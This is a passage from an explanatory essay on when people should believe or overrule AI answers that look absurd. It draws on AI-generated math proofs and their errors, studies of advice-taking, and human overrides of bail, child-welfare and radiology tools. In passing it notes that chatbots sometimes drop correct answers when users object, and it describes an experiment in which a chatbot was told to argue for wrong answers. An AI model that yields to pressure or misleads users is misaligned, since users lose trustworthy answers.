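Most surprising results take longer to check than that. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured an upper limit. For 80 years leading specialists believed him, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026). In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed the limit, using tools from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics far from geometry. Nine mathematicians confirmed the argument and published their account on the same day.

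One of them was Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Gowers recalls hearing about the result on a video call and spending the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He learned only the next morning that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He says he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail, so he had to rely on colleagues for part of the result he was vouching for.

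Sometimes the conclusion seems fine but the reasoning looks absurd. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even finding a good approximate answer is very hard. Dana Moshkovitz had spent many years working towards a proof and never doubted that the conjecture was true, though some of her colleagues did. In messages that Aaronson, her husband, published, she said the paper felt like the work of someone on psychedelics. Much of it was unclear, and it used earlier results without explaining how it got round known obstacles. She was right that the paper was badly explained, but it came with a Lean proof, and the computer's check of that proof shows that this was no reason to reject the theorem.

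#### The mistakes in the same release

These cases are famous because the answers held up, so they don't show that people should believe every surprising answer an AI gives about mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in its October release for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October. They add that this is normal in research mathematics, and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

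Someone who rejected everything surprising in the release would therefore have thrown out many correct results to avoid a few known mistakes. There may have been other mistakes, since Aaronson noted that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. OpenAI also selected which results to release. Leech and colleagues say it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so readers saw results for fewer than one in ten. Someone who asks a chatbot a hard question gets whatever it produces, including the kind of answer OpenAI might have left out.

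### Questions with no proof or quick test

Most questions people ask an AI system will never have a Lean proof, and many can't be checked as simply as by plugging three points into a formula. A user can sometimes test an answer by changing the question. In a Monty Hall game with 100 doors, the contestant picks one and the host, who knows where the car is, opens 98 others, all with goats. It is then much easier to believe that the other closed door probably hides the car. If the system's reasoning for three doors is sound, it should also work for 100, where the user's intuition is clearer and the reasoning is easier to judge.

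Playing the game enough times also works. In 20 games, there is about a 9% chance that switching will win no more than half, which would seem to support the wrong answer. In 100 games, the chance is less than one in 1,000. Many AI systems can write and run such a simulation, but the simulated host must know where the car is. If the host doesn't know, the program simulates a different problem, for which the answer is 50%.

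The facts behind an impression of absurdity are also worth checking. Grundmann cites the American television host Rosie O'Donnell, who thought it physically impossible for the World Trade Center towers to have collapsed in nine seconds, the time an object would take to fall freely from the top. The collapses took 14 to 16 seconds. At a steady acceleration, a 15-second fall speeds up only about 36% as quickly as free fall, so the structure below was slowing the collapse a great deal, even if 15 seconds may still sound too fast for such solid buildings. Engineers needed simulations to show that a collapse should take about that long, but anyone could have looked up the actual time.

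A user who has a specific reason for finding an answer absurd can tell the system what it is. Aaronson did this in 2025 when GPT-5 gave him a wrong answer to a research question. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Aaronson says that a sceptic might have laughed at the answer, but he explained how he knew it was wrong. GPT-5 apologised and tried again, and after a few rounds he had something useful. He could judge each new attempt because he knew the field. For a user who doesn't, an apology is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, since chatbots sometimes abandon correct answers when users object. A reply that addresses the objection is more useful, especially if it leads to something the user can check.

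The user can also ask why a correct answer would look so wrong. For the rope, a good explanation is that people judge the gap against the rope's length. Like the red lamp in Grundmann's example, this gives them a reason to expect the false impression even if the answer is right. But a language model can also write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. The rope explanation deserves belief because it implies that the gap should be the same around a football, which people can test.

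None of this helps much with a forecast or a piece of business advice that nobody can test before acting on it. The user can still collect the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, by noting which answers look absurd and waiting to see how they turn out, but this takes many answers. Even if one in seven absurd-looking answers were right, the first 20 would all prove wrong nearly 5% of the time. To show by the same standard that at least 95% of such answers are wrong, the user would need 59 wrong answers in a row, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

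## When people overrule a machine

Few people record the answers they found absurd, but in related research, psychologists have measured how much people listen to advice that is far from what they already think. Employers and courts also keep records of when staff overruled a machine, and sometimes of what happened next.

### Advice that is far from one's own answer

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then showed them another student's estimates and let them revise their own. If a student says 1905 and her adviser says 1830, the weight she gives the advice is the share of that 75-year gap she crosses when she revises, from 0 if she stays at 1905 to 1 if she switches to 1830. In the first of three studies, 30 students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, although their advisers were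 about as accurate as they were. At that weight, the student in the example would revise her answer to about 1885. The canal opened in 1869, close to the midpoint of the two estimates.

In the second study, a computer chose advice for 48 students that differed from their first estimates by an average of 24, 50 or 94 years. The half who knew more history gave the nearest advice a weight of 0.33 and the farthest 0.17. The other half gave the farthest advice a weight of 0.49, slightly more than they gave the nearest.

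The third study best tests whether this discounting is wise. The computer made up advice for 76 students by adding or subtracting years from their estimates, so that half the advice pointed towards the truth and half pointed away.

| Average weight of the advice | About 18 years away | About 43 years away | About 72 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable half, advice towards the truth | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
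| More knowledgeable half, advice away from the truth | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Less knowledgeable half, advice towards the truth | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Less knowledgeable half, advice away from the truth | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The students who knew more could tell good distant advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave the good advice too little weight. Their average error was 52 years. A student with that error should have moved about 70% of the way towards advice that was 72 years from their own estimate in the right direction, but these students moved 27% of the way. The students who knew less gave distant advice slightly more weight when it was bad than when it was good.

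People can give distant advice a low weight and still move a long way towards it. In six experiments, reported in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people move further the more distant the advice is, but cross a smaller share of the gap. The knowledgeable students in Yaniv's second study fit this pattern, moving roughly 8 years towards the nearest advice and 16 towards the farthest. Schultze and colleagues also found that advice very close to people's own estimates gets little weight, often because they see no need to change anything, but does make them more confident.

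Much the same happens when the adviser is an AI. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised February 2026) describes an experiment in which students estimated how much of a news article a human had written and how much an older language model had. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4, another student or a linguist. A larger gap between their own estimate and the adviser's made them more likely to use the advice at all, but they gave it less weight. They relied more on GPT-4 than on other students, and their accuracy improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

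It is less clear that people can tell when an AI's advice is good. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students advice from an early GPT model on multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. Neither the correctness of the advice nor a written justification significantly changed how much weight the students gave it. Participants did somewhat better on a visual task in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. When a person or a computer program disagreed with them, they switched answers about 30% of the time, and more often when their first answer had been wrong.

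A student in these experiments who is torn between 1905 and 1830 can sensibly settle on a year in between, but the diner who averages $43 and $450 gets $246.50, which is still more than the whole bill. When an answer looks absurd, a compromise is often the only response sure to be wrong, so studies that made people either follow a machine or overrule it are more informative.

### Child-welfare calls with the wrong score

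In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. The staff decide which calls the county should investigate. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault sometimes gave the tool a zero in place of the correct value from a family's record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Their data cover 11,802 referrals. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, since it would have meant giving staff false information about children at risk.

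The staff did well when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered investigations for almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. When the true score would have made an investigation mandatory, they were about equally likely to order one whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

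Staff did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the families that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparably clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

"Correct" here means what the tool would have calculated without the fault, which could also be wrong. The families' later outcomes are better evidence. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

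The staff may have overruled the absurd scores without noticing anything wrong with them. They heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, and a worker who relied mainly on those would often have made the right decision without wondering why the tool disagreed. They hadn't simply ignored the tool, though. Among families for whom an investigation should have been mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced.

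In Christensen's terms, the staff had an independent reason to discount many of the low scores, because they could see earlier cases that the tool had counted as zero.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

The hotline study shows that people can correct a broken tool. It is harder to tell whether they improve on a working one, and the most thorough evidence comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for things like age, earlier convictions and pending charges, then recommended either releasing or detaining the defendant before trial. The judges, who were free to ignore it, released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended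 releasing.

It is difficult to compare judges with an algorithm fairly, because a judge may overrule it out of greater leniency without thinking that its predictions are wrong. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed a court date or been arrested again, and compared that with how many of the people she released did so.

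The other difficulty is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so different judges saw similar defendants on average. Some judges released nearly everyone with a given score or lower. Angelova and colleagues used the behavior of those released defendants to estimate what the defendants detained by stricter judges would have done.

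In one study of bail decisions, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. These percentages of judges are estimates for the group, and most judges' individual results were too uncertain to identify reliably who was in the successful 10%.

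The law in this city allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so by the law's standard they still did worse, even if they were pursuing other aims, such as sparing a parent from jail. The pattern also held when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes.

The judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the others and overruled it about as often, for defendants with similar scores. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the bigger difference was how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The report on each defendant included details that didn't count towards the score, such as signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness. The less successful judges gave too little weight to such warnings and too much to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. In a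 survey, they also rated race and other demographic factors as more important than the successful judges did, while the successful judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money.

The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, although the case gave no information about those defendants.

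Public pressure changed judges' decisions without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed an algorithm's recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. The judges soon went back to their old habits, and misconduct hardly changed.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied whether staff compensated for a tool's fault, but didn't compare the staff with a tool that worked properly. The hotline staff might have done worse than such a tool, as most of the judges did worse than theirs. The judges also had less to add, because they usually decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes.

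Both tools only produced risk scores, and neither could explain its output or answer questions as a current language model can. The judges also weren't always overriding something that seemed absurd, since a recommendation to release a particular defendant can seem only slightly unwise. The bail study is therefore better evidence about ordinary disagreement with a machine than about dismissing an answer that seems obviously wrong, such as the $450 share.

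### Doctors, scans and second opinions

Pozzi and colleagues call harm to patients from doctors overruling a correct AI largely under-researched, and their example of harm from overruling a computer comes from a theme park. In June 2015, the computer controlling the Smiler, a roller coaster at Alton Towers in England, stopped a train full of passengers because an empty train had stalled further along the track. The staff hadn't realised the empty train was there, so they thought the stop was a fault and overrode it. The trains collided, seriously injuring five people.

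In 2025 Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported on about 260,000 breast screenings in Germany in which radiologists used AI software. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. This happened 3,959 times. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They dismissed the other 2,882 alerts. Researchers won't know how many of these dismissals were mistakes until they see which women develop cancer.

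The radiologists also overruled the software on some scans it had marked as normal. They sent 8,032 of these for further discussion and called back 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is one cancer for about every 95 women called back, compared with one for roughly every three when the radiologists accepted the software's alerts. The extra callbacks may still be worthwhile, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. A doctor can reasonably overrule a machine that is probably right if the burden of checking is small enough.

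Trials with language models suggest that doctors may sometimes fail to use good advice. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. The trial didn't show how much of the gap came from doctors rejecting correct suggestions and how much from asking GPT-4 the wrong questions. In a second trial in 2025, 92 doctors worked on treatment decisions. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by about 6.5 points, and the doctors who had it did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Both trials used a model that is now several generations old. Current models would give good advice more often, so doctors would have more opportunities to reject it.

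The timing of the advice also seems to matter. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study in which doctors diagnosed best when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis, and worst when they had no AI advice. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can at least see where the AI disagrees.

Pozzi and colleagues use their blood clot example to argue that what the doctor should do depends on what the doctor and the AI disagree about. They may have different evidence, because only the doctor has seen that the patient looks stable. They may agree on the evidence but weigh it differently, for instance by giving more or less importance to an earlier bleed. Or they may be cautious about different dangers, the AI about another clot and the doctor about bleeding.

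An AI's record of accuracy helps settle only some of these disagreements. If the doctor has seen something that the AI hasn't, she has a good reason to overrule it, however good its record. If she and the AI weigh the same evidence differently, a good record is strong evidence against her judgment. If they differ about which danger matters more, the recommendation may look absurd to her even though it contains no factual mistake, and she should ask the patient which danger matters more to them.

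The other obvious response is to ask a colleague. Lu, Wang and Yin tested something similar on an easier task in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024). In their first two experiments, 944 online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. Workers who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. In a third experiment, 336 workers could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked for one accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI.

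A second adviser who often disagrees makes people suspicious of good answers as well as bad ones. The problem could be worse for answers that look absurd to everyone. If a user asks two friends about the Monty Hall puzzle, both will probably say that switching makes no difference, leaving the AI alone in saying that it helps. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people discount an extreme opinion when they see it among a few others, which here would mean discounting the correct one.

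### What one absurd mistake does to later trust

A person who sees a machine make a ridiculous error may start overruling it on other questions. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson tested this by having people search for targets on a screen with the help of an automated aid. The aid missed easy targets for some people and only difficult ones for others. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and performed worse overall. They also disagreed with it more often on the difficult searches, where they needed it most.

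People may react less strongly to today's AI systems. In Anthis and colleagues' bidding experiment, it made little difference whether people had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams or on hard ones. Perhaps people have grown used to systems that do some tasks very well and others very badly. The tasks were also quite different, so the two results may not conflict.

People seem to trust a chatbot highly at first, then less as they learn it has been wrong. In a further experiment by Jones and colleagues, people accepted a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. In their first experiment, 123 students found out after each conversation whether they had been right. A chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded 56% of those it disagreed with on the first question and 35% on the fourth. But on a fifth question, which the researchers had chosen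 because the students were unsure of it, the chatbot persuaded 61%, even though it had been wrong on the previous four.

The students could also tell that the chatbot was often wrong, but not why. They thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead them, though the researchers had in fact instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The reason matters when deciding whether to trust its other answers, because an honest mistake about physics is weak evidence of how the chatbot will do on history, while a chatbot told to mislead could be wrong about anything.

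Users usually notice absurd mistakes on their own, but subtle mistakes reduce trust only if someone points them out. The mistakes users know about are therefore mostly absurd ones, and a system that makes a few of these may lose more trust than one that makes many subtle mistakes.

How far to generalise from a silly error is a separate question. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people seeing how a language model did on one question and predicting how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance didn't always match their predictions. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions that people chose to give them. People who see a model answer a hard question well may trust it on questions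 that seem similar but that it gets wrong.

People have good reason to generalise this way about each other. A pupil who can't add three-digit numbers almost certainly can't do long division, because long division requires addition and schools teach addition first. Language models don't learn in that order, so one that handles hard problems well can still fail the car wash question.

Stronger models got fewer of Wu and colleagues' trick questions wrong, so a user choosing between two systems can learn a little from which one makes silly mistakes. Within a single system, failing an easy question mainly predicts failures of the same kind. The models in that study usually had the knowledge they failed to apply, so other questions with similar wording might mislead them too. If a system gives $450 as a share of a $215 bill, the user should check the next bill carefully, but the mistake is much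 weaker evidence about whether the system can explain a tax rule.

### What goes with good overrides

The most consistent advantage people have is relevant information that the machine didn't have. The hotline staff had the call and the full records, and the best judges made good use of details outside the risk score. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

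The less successful judges had the same reports but did worse because of how they used them, so extra information isn't enough by itself. More freedom to overrule can also mean more chances to make mistakes. In another study that Angelova and colleagues describe, managers who more often overruled a hiring recommendation ended up with worse employees. Someone who wants to overrule a machine because of information it doesn't have, such as an out-of-state address, should therefore ask whether that information predicts the outcome.

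Feedback helps when it is prompt and covers both kinds of mistake. Shaw and Nave's participants became better at rejecting wrong answers when they earned money for correct ones and learned the result immediately. Bail judges get feedback mainly on one kind of mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she may well hear about it, but if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble, she has no way to find out. A radiologist who dismisses an alert may wait years to learn whether it was right. Users who reject an AI's answer and never look it up get no feedback.

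Years of experience did not distinguish the good judges from the bad ones. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition would lead us to expect this when feedback is so poor. Knowing the subject is more useful. Yaniv's more knowledgeable students were better at telling good advice from bad when it was far from their own estimates, although they had probably never practised this.

Practice without the machine may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the hotline staff had learned to read family records before the tool existed. They ask whether people who start the job with a score on the screen will be as good at noticing when it is wrong, but they can't tell from their data, which end in December 2017.
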